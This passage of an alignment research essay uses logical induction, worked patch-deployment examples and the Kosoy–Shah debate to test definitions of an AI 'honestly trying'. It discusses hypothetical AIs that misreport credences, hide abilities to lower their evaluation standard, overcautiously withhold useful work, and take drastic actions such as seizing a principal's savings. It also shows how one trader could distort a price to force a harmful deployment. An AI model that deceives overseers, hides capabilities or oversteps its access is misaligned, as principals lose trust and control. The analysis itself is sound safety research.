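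The requirement also assumes that the AI has one set of expectations, which may be false of a system built from parts. The researcher Wei Dai imagined an imitation of a well-meaning human that consults a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the machine's work on the answer destroys the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence. Christiano replied that the machine isn't aligned when it gets such questions, and that the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the human would ask them. He thought that if a system's parts have different aims, it may make no sense to say the whole system is trying to do one thing. He mostly had roughly coherent systems in mind, and the definition of honest trying has to assume rough coherence too.

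### Patches that are right 70 percent of the time

Suppose an AI maintains its principal's software and writes one patch a day. Deploying a correct patch is worth +1 to her, deploying a faulty one is worth −4, and holding a patch back is worth 0. If the AI's credence that a patch is correct is p, deploying it has an expected utility of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4,

which is above 0 only if p is above 0.8. The threshold is easy to see after rescaling. A faulty patch then has a utility of 0, a correct one has a utility of 1, and holding back has a utility of 0.8, so the AI should deploy exactly when its credence exceeds 0.8.

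Suppose also that 70 percent of these patches are correct, and that no efficient rule can select a group of them with a different long-run share of correct patches. The deductive process eventually settles whether each patch is correct, whether or not the AI deployed it. An AI with a credence of 0.7 in each patch expects deployment to be worth −0.5 and holds the patch back. An AI with a credence of 0.95 expects deployment to be worth 0.75 and deploys every time, so judged by its own credence, it is doing its best for her. But each deployment is actually worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average.

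A trader can sell this AI a share in "today's patch is correct" for 95 cents. The trader loses 5 cents if the patch is correct and gains 95 cents if it is faulty, for an average gain of 25 cents. To limit its possible losses, the trader sells one share and waits until the deductive process has settled whether that patch is correct before selling another.

"The first patch written after the last bet was settled" is an efficient rule for selecting patches, so 70 percent of the patches the trader bets on are correct in the long run. After 1,000 settled bets, the trader has typically lost 35 dollars on 700 correct patches and gained 285 dollars on 300 faulty ones. If the first hundred patches all happened to be correct, it would be down 5 dollars. But its settled bets eventually gain about 25 cents each on average, so its running total on them has a minimum, and the one unsettled bet can lower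 its worth by at most another 5 cents. The trader exploits the AI because its worth has a lower bound and no upper bound.

A trader that sells a share in every patch may fail, because its open bets can pile up. If the deductive process doesn't settle the nth patch until day 2^n, 991 bets are still open on day 1,000. The trader could lose almost 50 dollars on them, and that amount keeps growing. If the deductive process settled every patch within 30 days, the same trader would never risk more than about 1.50 dollars on its open bets.

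The trader's profit is closely related to the harm to the principal. Deploying a patch is worth the same as owning five shares in its correctness and paying 4 dollars. A trader that sells five shares instead of one gains an average of 1.25 dollars per patch, which is the gap between the 0.75 dollars the AI expected and the −0.5 dollars the principal got. More generally, suppose an AI keeps choosing one action over another although the chosen action does worse by L on average. The AI rates the chosen action at least as highly as the other, to within e, so a trader that bets on the difference between their utilities gains at least L − e per round on average. This becomes exploitation if an efficient rule can identify these occasions, the utilities of both actions become known, and the trader can limit its stake. Actions whose results never become known need separate treatment.

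The criterion also detects excessive caution. If 90 percent of the patches were correct, deploying them would be worth 0.5 on average. An AI that still had a credence of 0.7 would hold them all back, perhaps because its training punished visible mistakes more than missed opportunities. A trader could buy shares at 70 cents and gain an average of 20 cents on each.

Some errors in credence make no difference to what the AI does. With 70 percent of patches correct, an AI with a credence of 0.5 holds them back, as it should, but a trader can still exploit it by buying at 50 cents. The AI therefore fails the test even though its principal has lost nothing. Its error would matter, however, if her stakes changed. Suppose she installs a system that undoes faulty patches quickly, so that she loses only 1.5 from a fault. The threshold for deploying drops to 0.6, and deploying is now worth 0.7 − 0.45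 = 0.25 on average. An AI with a credence of 0.7 starts deploying as soon as it learns of the change, while the AI with a credence of 0.5 still holds back and forgoes that gain. Her stakes will vary in ways nobody can list in advance, so it is reasonable to require accurate credences and not just the right action at today's stakes.

The theorem on pseudorandom sequences implies that if an AI meets the criterion, its credence in the nth patch approaches 0.7. At the original stakes, an AI that tries honestly therefore deploys only finitely many of these patches, though the criterion doesn't limit how many.

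### Where an AI can go wrong

An AI may have a credence of 0.7 and deploy the patch anyway. Perhaps it compares its options badly, or perhaps it wants something other than what its principal wants, such as a high count of deployed patches. No trader can profit from this AI, because its prices are fine. It fails the requirement to nearly maximise expected utility, but that requirement alone doesn't distinguish poor optimisation from a different goal. To tell them apart, one has to look at the pattern of mistakes. An AI that compares its options badly should sometimes hold back patches that it rates at 0.9, but an AI that wants a high count of deployed patches won't.

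The AI with a credence of 0.95 maximises expected utility flawlessly, but its beliefs are convenient. The criterion was designed to catch this kind of failure. It does not depend on where the credence came from, so it treats an AI whose training rewarded optimism about patches the same as one that is merely bad at judging them. The second AI fails only if it keeps making an error that a procedure that uses little compute could exploit, long after thousands of results have come in, so the criterion is less harsh than it may seem. We would not say that a doctor who never looks at what happened to her patients is honestly trying to cure them, even if she sincerely believes in her treatments.

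False reports are harder to deal with. Suppose an AI privately has a credence of 0.7 but tells its principal 0.95 so that she approves the patch. Its reports also form a sequence of prices, which a trader could exploit, so the criterion detects this lie if we apply it to the AI's reports as well as its beliefs.

But it misses a subtler one. Suppose the AI has enough computing power to work out which patches are faulty, though no efficient trader can. It could deploy only the correct ones, which would be worth 0.7 per patch on average. Instead it reports 0.7 for every patch and holds them all back. No efficient trader can profit from a price of 0.7, so its reports meet the criterion, and holding back is the right decision at that credence. An AI that couldn't tell the patches apart could appropriately act and report in the same way. Only the requirement that the same expectations guide its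 acts and its reports excludes this AI, because it secretly has credences near 0 and 1. This is a serious weakness if we can observe only the reports, since an AI that meets the criterion must have more computing power than the traders that test it.

An AI can also fail by not thinking. Suppose it could find out whether each patch is correct by testing it for an hour, which would reduce the value to the principal by 0.2. Testing first and deploying only the correct patches would be worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 per patch on average, which is better than holding every patch back. An AI that never runs the test and has a credence of 0.7 that each patch is correct has accurate credences, given how little it has thought. But it fails to maximise expected utility if "test first" is one of its available actions. If it never considers testing, whether it fails depends on how widely we interpret "available".

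Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm makes no decisions of this kind, since it doesn't "think about what to think about". The criterion can help only indirectly. If an AI excuses itself by expecting tests to be useless, a trader can bet against that expectation too when someone does run a test.

### How much competence to demand

Polynomial time is a convenient limit on the traders, with no moral significance. But if we use the criterion to define honest trying, the choice of traders determines which mistakes count as honest.

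Suppose the 70 percent figure is an average over two kinds of patch. A quarter of the patches change the database, and only 25 percent of those are correct. The other three quarters do not, and 85 percent of them are correct. Deploying the second kind is worth 0.25 per patch on average. An AI that ignores the difference has a credence of 0.7 that each patch is correct, so it deploys none of them and forgoes this benefit.

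If the traders can see only the day's price and the number of correct patches so far, they can't exploit this AI. It then passes as honestly trying, even though it could have done better just by checking which files each patch changes. If traders can also read the list of files, one of them will buy shares in the second kind of patch at 70 cents and gain 15 cents on each, on average, so the same AI fails. A negligent AI can therefore pass the test if the class of traders is too weak.

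At the other extreme, if the traders have time to verify every patch completely on the day the AI writes it, they can buy shares in the correct ones and sell shares in the faulty ones. To avoid being exploited, the AI must soon be nearly certain, and right, about almost every patch. An AI without time for such checks would count as acting in bad faith whenever it gave the sensible answer of 0.7. If the traders can run any program for as long as they like, no computable agent passes.

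Any fixed class also conflicts with Christiano's separation of alignment from knowledge and ability, because a small AI and a large one could have the same motives and habits of reasoning, yet only the large one would pass. He did allow an exception, though, for an assistant that can't even recognise its principal or communicate with her. It may be meaningless to ask whether such an assistant is aligned with her.

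A class that depends on the AI fits his view better. It could include every trader that runs in, say, a hundredth of the AI's computing time. The AI would then fail only if it kept missing patterns it could have found with a small part of its resources, which is close to what people mean by negligence. The class could instead include the methods the AI uses elsewhere. If the AI checks which files have changed when it reviews other people's patches, it should do the same for its own. This second option gives the AI a reason to hide its abilities, because each one it hides lowers the standard it has to meet. The first option has less of this problem because computing time is harder to hide.

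The choice bears on Dai's complaint that Christiano's definition moves some crucial problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Anyone who shares this concern can demand more competence as part of honest trying. If some efficient method can recognise misleading arguments of a certain kind, and the faults in those arguments eventually become known, then an AI that keeps giving them high credence will fail a test whose class includes that method.

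### Kosoy and Shah on flawed beliefs

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah argued at length about whether it is useful to define alignment in terms of trying. Shah liked Christiano's definition because it splits the problem into motivation and competence. He thought motivation was the urgent part, since an AI that tries to do what we want may make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Kosoy replied that intent alignment is too ill-defined to build on, and that whatever part of it is well-defined is too weak to address the core of the problem.

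One of Kosoy's examples was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. Suppose the machine's assumptions about human behaviour are inadequate, and it infers an entirely wrong goal. Kosoy asked whether the machine is still intent-aligned, since it is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is. She saw no clear line between being wrong about what the user wants and pursuing something unrelated. She concluded that intent alignment seems to depend on how we interpret an algorithm, whereas "actual safety is not a matter of interpretation".

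Shah answered that the machine she described was not intent-aligned, though he acknowledged some fuzziness. He thought it even clearer that the machine was not corrigible, meaning roughly that it would not keep itself open to correction by its user. He also agreed that intent alignment depends on interpretation, though not necessarily a human's. An interpretation of what an algorithm is doing can still be good evidence about whether it is safe.

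In Kosoy's more extreme example, a well-meaning AI called Alpha comes to believe that it is living in a simulation controlled by a hostile superintelligence called Beta. Alpha takes an irreversible action that would be good for the user in the simulated world, but Alpha is in the real world, where the action is a catastrophe. Shah thought this was possible in theory but would be surprising, especially if developers deliberately train for corrigibility. If Alpha can predict that the user would object, it is hard to call it intent-aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might not predict an objection, because the user in the simulated world would approve.

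Kosoy proposed to restrict Alpha's prior, the credences it starts out with, to hypotheses under which some moves are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user suitably limited questions. No hypothesis could then force Alpha to act without consulting the user. She granted that intent alignment would also work with the right prior, but said that its success would then depend entirely on the assumptions about the prior. If an agent maximises what it expects the user truly wants, we can always call it intent-aligned and its disasters innocent mistakes. Unless its prior contains specific assumptions about what the user wants, "such an agent can be anything at all".

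Shah asked whether this was equally true of Kosoy's own programme, which aims to prove limits on how much a user can expect to lose by relying on an AI. Kosoy agreed that such proofs need assumptions. A proof can show that the assumptions are sufficient, but evidence that they are realistic has to come from elsewhere, such as physics, cognitive science or experiments with machine learning.

They also disagreed about priorities. Shah saw no argument that the simulation scenario was likely. He thought the first very capable AIs might not think about simulations, and that it might be impossible to construct a hypothesis that would convince them. He considered it more urgent to prevent an AI from pursuing a goal that people don't want. He supposed, using numbers he called very made up, that intent alignment would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 3 percent, while Kosoy's programme would reduce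 it to 1 percent. People could then solve intent alignment first and work on the prior afterwards. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is severe enough and the solution may take a long time to find.

Shah compared their positions to two machines for judging whether 21 coin tosses produce more heads or tails. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each toss 1 percent of the time. Machine B never errs but has only a 50 percent chance of being finished in time. Machine A is right about the majority roughly 97 percent of the time. Someone who attempts machine B, and guesses if it isn't ready, is right only 75 percent of the time. The comparison assumes that the easy method's errors are small and independent, and Kosoy's point about Beta was that they may not be.

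Kosoy tried to test the idea on one of her own proposals. In this scheme, an AI learns by questioning its user. She listed 14 features, including ways of handling inconsistent answers, changing preferences and risky actions, and said she couldn't tell which of them intent alignment required. Shah replied that five would follow from intent alignment and that four others were only ways of implementing it. Kosoy didn't understand the answer, and they dropped the subject.

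Shah and Kosoy's underlying disagreement was about mathematics. Shah imagined an engineer who proves that a bridge is safe by assuming that the forces on it never exceed some limit. The bridge then collapses because of resonance, which the engineer hadn't considered. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the equations of motion, so a proof that covered all forces of a given size and range of frequencies would cover resonance too, even if the engineer had never heard of it. The logical induction criterion is more like the proof Kosoy describes, because it catches convenient optimism, excessive caution and neglected patterns without listing the ways beliefs can go wrong.

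### How far the criterion answers Kosoy

The criterion partly answers Kosoy's worry about interpretation. Take an AI that keeps deploying patches of which 70 percent are correct. We can describe it as sharing its principal's utility and having a credence of 0.95. We can equally well describe it as having a credence of 0.7 and caring less about faults. If it counts a faulty patch as a loss of only 2, deploying has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so it deploys. We can't tell from its choices alone which description is right. But under the first a trader can exploit its beliefs, and under the second it isn't maximising its principal's utility, so either way it isn't honestly trying. When a decision recurs and we learn the results, we can often judge whether the AI is honestly trying without settling her question of where mistaken belief ends and a different goal begins.

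On a third description, which returns to her example of inverse reinforcement learning, the AI may believe that its *principal* thinks a faulty patch costs only 2. If the principal eventually states what each fault cost her, and the AI treats her statements as settling the question, a trader can bet on them and the criterion applies as before. But an AI that learns from behaviour may never get such statements. Someone who always buys oranges may like oranges and buy what they like, or may like apples and buy what they don't like. Both hypotheses predict the same purchases, so a trader can't profit by betting on one against the other when only purchases settle the bets. The criterion therefore corrects bad assumptions about human behaviour when they lead to bad predictions, but not when they fit the behaviour perfectly and imply the wrong values.

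Beta is a bigger problem. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* moves somewhat away from the intuition that an AI with sound beliefs would be immune to such attacks, following its author's conversations with Demski, Kosoy, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. It discusses this intuition as applied to the universal distribution, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. On this view, if a predictor that reasons properly takes seriously that it may be in a simulation, and expects the simulators to interfere, then we should take this seriously too, and the interference isn't really an attack.

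*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that one can believe a prior is nearly optimal for prediction without trusting it to make decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses when they occur. Suppose an AI's credences are accurate for all but one of a million patches, and that patch erases all of its principal's backups. The AI's average error is tiny and a trader can make at most a dollar per share from the mistake, even though the principal loses everything.

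The criterion does offer some protection against errors in important cases. Suppose a critical patch comes up only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A trader can bet only on those days, so an AI that is persistently overconfident about critical patches fails the criterion, however rare they are. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* suggests a measure of accuracy that gives important cases more weight, and the criterion in effect includes every such weighting that an efficient rule can compute, as long as the important cases never run out. But an AI can still meet the criterion after any finite number of lapses, and Beta needs only one.

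Non-dogmatism makes Kosoy's remedy harder to apply. If the hypothesis that the AI is in Beta's simulation agrees with everything the AI observes and the axioms don't rule it out, a logical inductor's credence in it can't converge to 0. To exclude the hypothesis, someone would have to add its denial to the axioms and vouch for that addition. A small credence does little harm when utilities lie between 0 and 1, since a credence of one in a million can change a choice only when the options are almost tied. But the criterion sets no upper limit on the AI's credence in Beta when it makes an important decision.

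The remaining option is to change how the AI acts on its expectations. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses a method in which an AI keeps a list of, say, its 100 best hypotheses and makes a prediction only when they agree. Otherwise it asks for feedback and drops the hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. If at least one hypothesis on the list is harmless and always as accurate as the rest, a malign one can't control the output. In the patch example, the AI would deploy only if all 100 hypotheses gave the patch a probability above 0.8. Like Kosoy's restricted prior, this protects the principal by making the AI ask before it acts. It also departs from maximising expected utility, and a single hypothesis that always gives patches a low probability can block every one until feedback removes it from the list.

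## What the criterion says about one belief on one day

An AI can make any finite number of mistakes and still meet the logical induction criterion, but Beta, the hostile superintelligence in Kosoy's example, needs it to make only one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does (closure under finite perturbations). In their example, someone ruins a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to 0. On that day its credence is 0 in both "1+1=2" and the negation, yet it is still a logical inductor.

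The theorem holds because a trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day. Suppose a trader exploits the ruined sequence. A second trader could copy it on every day except the 23rd, when it places no order. The first trader's later orders may depend on the prices of day 23, so the second trader's program stores the ruined prices for that day and uses them instead of the original ones. From day 24 on, both traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their worths never differ by more than the first trader could win or lose on day 23. The second trader therefore exploits the original sequence.

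No finite record of an agent's credences can show whether the agent meets the criterion. After any record of 10,000 days, good or bad, the agent passes if it uses LIA's prices from then on, and fails if it prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents from then on. A proof about the agent's program could settle the question, as it does for LIA, but training an AI doesn't produce such a proof.

The definition of honest trying has the same gap. The AI that was certain its principal's bank would fail that night moved her savings into an account only it controlled. Its prices can still meet the criterion if it never makes such an error again, and the transfer had the highest expected utility of any action at that night's prices. The AI was therefore trying honestly by the definition, even though she lost control of her savings.

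### No deadline for learning

Convergence times are uncomputable, so no program can calculate for every sentence when the AI's early mistakes will end. If one could, a sentence whose price was not close to 1 by the calculated time could not be a theorem, and these times would reveal which sentences are provable. A principal willing to accept early mistakes therefore cannot always calculate how long to keep the AI away from important decisions.

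This applies to every logical inductor, including any far more efficient than LIA. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute its prices and how quickly those prices converge, and they leave the size of that trade-off as an open problem.

### What LIA does guarantee

The criterion limits no trader to any particular profit, but LIA does. Recall that LIA merges all the traders into one firm, which includes a copy of trader k with budget b and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The firm's worth always stays below 1 dollar. All the other copies together can lose the firm at most 2 dollars. So this copy can make the firm less than 3 dollars, and undoing the multiplication gives

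gain of trader k with budget b < 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars,

on every day and in every open world.

For the tenth trader with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is 6,144 dollars. Suppose this trader sells shares in patches at 95 cents when only 70 percent of the patches are correct, gaining an average of 25 cents per bet. LIA could keep making the error for about 24,576 settled bets. The trader waits for each bet to settle before making another. If each bet takes 30 days to settle and the AI writes one patch a day, the error could last about 737,000 patches, or two thousand years.

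A trader that stakes a fixed share of its wealth reaches the limit much sooner. Suppose it starts with 1 dollar and stakes about 26 percent of its wealth on each patch. At a price of 95 cents, its wealth falls by 26 percent when a patch is correct and grows sixfold when a patch is faulty. Seven correct patches and three faulty ones multiply its wealth by about 25, so it typically reaches 6,144 dollars after about 27 settled patches.

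Even this makes LIA look better than it is, because the tenth program in a list of all programs is unlikely to do anything useful. A 100-bit program comes at around position 2^100, so it doesn't join the firm until day 2^100, a number with 31 digits. The limit on its gains, in dollars, has more than 10^29 digits. The argument works for any positive weights that add up to 1, and weights that shrink more slowly would lower the limits for later traders. If 1/(k(k+1)) replaces 2^(−k), the tenth trader's limit falls from 6,144 dollars to 660, but trader k would still have to wait until day k.

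### Buying one price

LIA's construction also shows how a trader could deliberately distort a single price. MarketMaker searches for a price at which the combined order gains almost nothing, so a trader can move the price by placing a large enough order.

Suppose a fault in today's patch would erase the principal's backups. Nobody has noticed this risk, so the AI will deploy the patch if its credence that the patch is correct exceeds the usual 0.8. After weighting, all the traders but one together order (0.7 − p)/10 shares at price p. On their own, they would set the price at 0.7, and the AI would not deploy the patch. The remaining trader, fifth on the list, orders 0.64 of a share at any price. The weights of its copies add up to 1/32, so it adds 0.02 shares to the combined order. The combined order is now zero at a price of 0.9, so the AI deploys the patch. If the patch is faulty, the principal's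 backups are erased, but the trader loses only 58 cents, which is within even its smallest budget.

The trader can't repeat this many times, because each loss uses up part of its budget. A trader far down the list has too little weight to do it, at least at first. The 30th trader would need to order about 21 million shares to have the same effect. But Budgeter lets a trader risk its past winnings as well as its original budget, so a trader that bets well for years can build up a large share of the firm's money and stake it all on one sentence.

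How far the price then moves depends on how much the other traders bet against the attacker. At 90 cents, a buyer risks 90 cents a share and a seller only 10 cents, so if the other traders staked everything they had, the attacker would need nine times their wealth to push the price that high. But if they think the patch has a 70 percent chance of being correct, they have good reason not to stake everything against it, since that would probably ruin them. The criterion limits the attacker's long-run gains from such bets, but not the harm one bad decision can do to the principal.

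### Was it unreasonable to expect 2?

A single belief is hard to assess even when no attacker is involved. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 later methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

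In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, and several mathematicians then derived the same bound in other ways. Shpilka (2026) wrote one account, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4, and formalised that value in the proof checker Lean.

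Suppose a principal asked an AI in August 2026 whether to fund a search for a method that takes close to n² operations. The AI recommended the project because it had a credence of 0.9 that the exponent was 2, and the money was wasted. Was the AI honestly trying?

The criterion doesn't settle this. If the AI had held that credence every day since 1969, a trader that sold it one share a day would have made nearly 19,000 dollars. But the profits stop once the AI lowers its credence to 0, so this is not exploitation. An AI with a credence of 0.1, or one that had been completely certain of 2 for 57 years, could also meet the criterion.

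The mistake isn't much evidence either, since anyone who gives many claims a credence of 0.9 should expect about a tenth of them to be false. The calibration theorems could help only if the claim belonged to an endless list of similar ones, and it fits on many possible lists. One list might contain conjectures that many specialists believed, and another might contain claims that a quantity equals its obvious lower limit, which nobody had proved in half a century. The share of true claims might be high on the first list and low on the second. Even if we knew both shares, the theorems constrain only averages over each list.

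To judge the AI, we would want to know what it had considered. The best methods for multiplying matrices had improved for decades, which was some reason to expect an exponent of 2. But they were still far from 2, and the best lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², showed only that the task requires a constant factor more than n² multiplications. An AI that reached a credence of 0.9 by weighing this evidence seems more reasonable than one that reached 0.9 by counting opinions.

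### A fixed list of traders and a deadline

The simplest repair is to make the betting test finite. Suppose an examiner chooses 1,000 traders, allows each to lose 1 dollar, and fails the agent if any of them gains 1,000 dollars by day 10,000. An agent is sure to pass if it runs LIA's method on this list, with equal weights and every trader active from the first day. The traders can win almost nothing as a group, so one of them can gain only about what the other 999 lose. If the list includes the trader that stakes 26 percent of its wealth, an agent that keeps pricing the patches at 95 cents typically fails after about 21 settled bets.

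This test can fail an agent for even one belief. If the agent's credence in a claim is 0.9, a trader with 1 dollar to lose can sell ten shares at 90 cents each and gain 9 dollars if the claim is false. If the credence is 0.9999, the trader can sell 10,000 shares and gain 9,999 dollars. So a credence of 0.9 that the exponent was 2 passes, but a credence of 0.9999 fails if any trader on the list bet against it. The threshold for failing has to be high because, with 1,000 traders, some will win bets at long odds by luck.

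An error at a moderate credence doesn't violate the criterion, however much it harms the principal. Suppose the agent had a credence of 0.95 that a patch was safe, and the patch erased the backups. A trader who risked 1 dollar betting against the patch could gain only 19 dollars. The examiner also has to choose which traders to test against, and the agent can be arbitrarily wrong about anything those traders don't bet on.

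### Guarantees from a finite sample

Work on fairness and forecasting has produced a more developed finite test. A forecaster is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if its forecasts are calibrated within each group as well as overall. Suppose again that a quarter of an AI's patches change the database, and that 25 percent of those are correct, compared with 85 percent of the rest. A credence of 0.7 in every patch is calibrated overall but not multicalibrated for these two groups.

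Outcome indistinguishability generalises this idea. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) describes a set of tests, fixed in advance, for telling real outcomes from simulated ones. The simulation draws an outcome for each case at random, using the forecaster's probability. The forecasts pass if every test gives nearly the same average result on real and simulated outcomes. One test might measure the share of patches that change the database and are correct. The real share is 6.25 percent, but a simulation based on a credence of 0.7 gives 17.5 percent, so the AI fails.

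The idea is closely related to defensive forecasting. *Defensive Generation* (2026) traces the definition to 2021 work by Dwork and colleagues, and the version in which forecasts arrive one at a time to 1998 work on calibration and Vovk's 2007 paper. The tests play the role of the traders, but they have a fixed tolerance and need only a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, implies that about 8,500 independent patches with known results are enough to check 1,000 such tests to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

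One family of tests bears directly on decisions. Each test compares the loss from the action the forecast recommends with the loss from a rival rule's action. If an AI passes, the advantage it expects over each rival is close, on average, to the advantage it really has. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* shows that passing this family of tests is equivalent in power to being calibrated overall and right on average within each group. It also shows that a weaker property, making decisions that do at least nearly as well as every rival's for a range of loss functions, doesn't require forecasts to be right on average. So good decisions are not enough to show that an AI's credences are accurate.

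*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a method that learns such forecasts from a finite sample, for any finite collection of tests with results between −1 and 1. The guarantee holds with probability at least 2/3 over the sample and the randomness in training. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves a minimum sample size for a broad class of forecasts, because a forecaster with small multicalibration error would reveal which of several possible sources produced the data, and too small a sample can't contain this information. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists forecasts with more than two outcomes, and systems that generate content, such as AI assistants that write text, among the cases that still need efficient and meaningful definitions.

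A finite record can show that an AI's credences fail a test of this kind, which improves on the logical induction criterion. But the result is an average over many cases. If one patch in a million erases the backups, the AI's credence about that patch can change the average result of any test by at most about one millionth, far less than a tolerance of 0.05. A special test for such patches would need many examples of them. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample, but an adversary like Beta would choose one that doesn't. For the exponent of matrix multiplication, there is no obvious source to sample from.

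### Judging an estimate by its arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been working on a standard that could apply to a single estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, which need not be proofs, and returns the best guess in light of those arguments. It treats parts of a problem as independent unless an argument connects them.

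*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* gives the example of taking the sixth digit after the decimal point in each of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120, and adding these 20 digits. Someone who hasn't computed any of them should expect each digit to be 4.5 on average and the sum to be 90. An argument that the first of the 20 digits is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. The true sum is 78, but 90 was still the right estimate for someone who had computed nothing. This verdict doesn't depend on how the estimator does on other sums, and it is the sort of verdict we wanted on the AI that expected an exponent of 2.

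Nobody has found a general estimator that behaves this way. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem was whether any estimator can accept sound uses of independence without also accepting spurious arguments. The later paper proposed that an estimator's prediction of its own estimate after receiving more arguments should equal its present estimate. This resembles the self-trust of a logical inductor, but an estimator could satisfy the rule trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The alternative is to require that errors average out over a known set of problems. The paper proves that finding an estimator of this kind is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, for the simple-looking task of estimating the expected product of several correlated normal variables. This holds even if the estimator only has to combine a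 few simple predictors linearly.

In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposed the matching sampling principle, roughly that an estimator based on an understanding of a neural network's structure can predict the network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs can. The researchers were interested in rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Its probability is 10^−18, so observing it would take about 10^18 random inputs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

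ARC has since shown that this works for some networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it beat random sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events. However, these networks were untrained. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

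ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic". Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that the word has no clear definition and offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Logical induction does almost the opposite, because its traders gain influence through their track records. The mechanistic approach is better suited to the patch that erases the backups, because 999,999 harmless patches are little evidence about one that differs from them all, but an analysis of what the patch does might reveal the danger before anyone deploys it.

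"Mechanistic" has turned out to be hard to define. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling, in the following sense. The squared error of sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, whereas some mechanistic estimator would always keep the corresponding sum finite. If that were true, researchers could have searched for estimators with this property instead of arguing about which ones were mechanistic. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. An internal OpenAI model had found it, and they had verified it in Lean. They regard it as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which it doesn't refute. They had also noticed that some refined sampling methods keep the sum finite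 without being mechanistic, so the property would have been an imperfect substitute for a definition even if the conjecture had been true.

An estimator could judge the AI's credence of 0.9 only if it could take in decades of improving methods and weak lower bounds and return a probability that the exponent is 2. ARC's working estimators only return averages over random inputs, and only for a few kinds of computation. For now, mathematicians have to judge whether the AI weighed the evidence well.

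## Expectations that no outcome ever tests

A trader can correct an AI's credences only through bets that are eventually settled, and some never are. If an AI never phones its principal, it doesn't learn how she would have responded. There may also never be a theorem or observation that establishes what she would value after a lifetime of reflection. The definition of honest trying depends on both kinds of expectation, because the AI has to compare its action with the alternatives and score them all by what she wants.

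### Called-off bets

Let A be "the AI phones her today" and B be "the call makes her furious". The AI's credence in B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. If A costs 2 cents and "A and B" costs 1.8 cents, this credence is 0.9.

A trader who thinks 0.9 is far too high can sell one share of "A and B" for 1.8 cents and buy 0.9 shares of A for the same amount, so the trade costs nothing overall. If the AI phones and she doesn't mind, the trader gains 90 cents. If she is furious, the trader loses 10 cents. If the AI doesn't phone, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

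In the shopping example, buying apples on a credence of 0.8 had an expected utility of 8, and phoning first had one of 9. An AI that expects its principal to be furious if it phones might assign phoning an expected utility of 2. It then buys apples every week without asking, and she loses 1 unit of utility per trip on average. A trader that correctly bets she wouldn't mind the call never profits, because the AI's mistaken credence stops it from phoning, so the bet is never settled.

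Treating the utility of phoning as a quantity in its own right, instead of conditioning on the call, doesn't help. Shares in that quantity never settle unless the axioms or the observations determine its value.

### Five dollars or ten

The simplest version is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to show how hard it is for an agent to reason about actions it won't take. An agent can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. Suppose it faces this choice every day, expects 5 dollars from taking the 5 and nothing from taking the 10, and therefore takes the 5.

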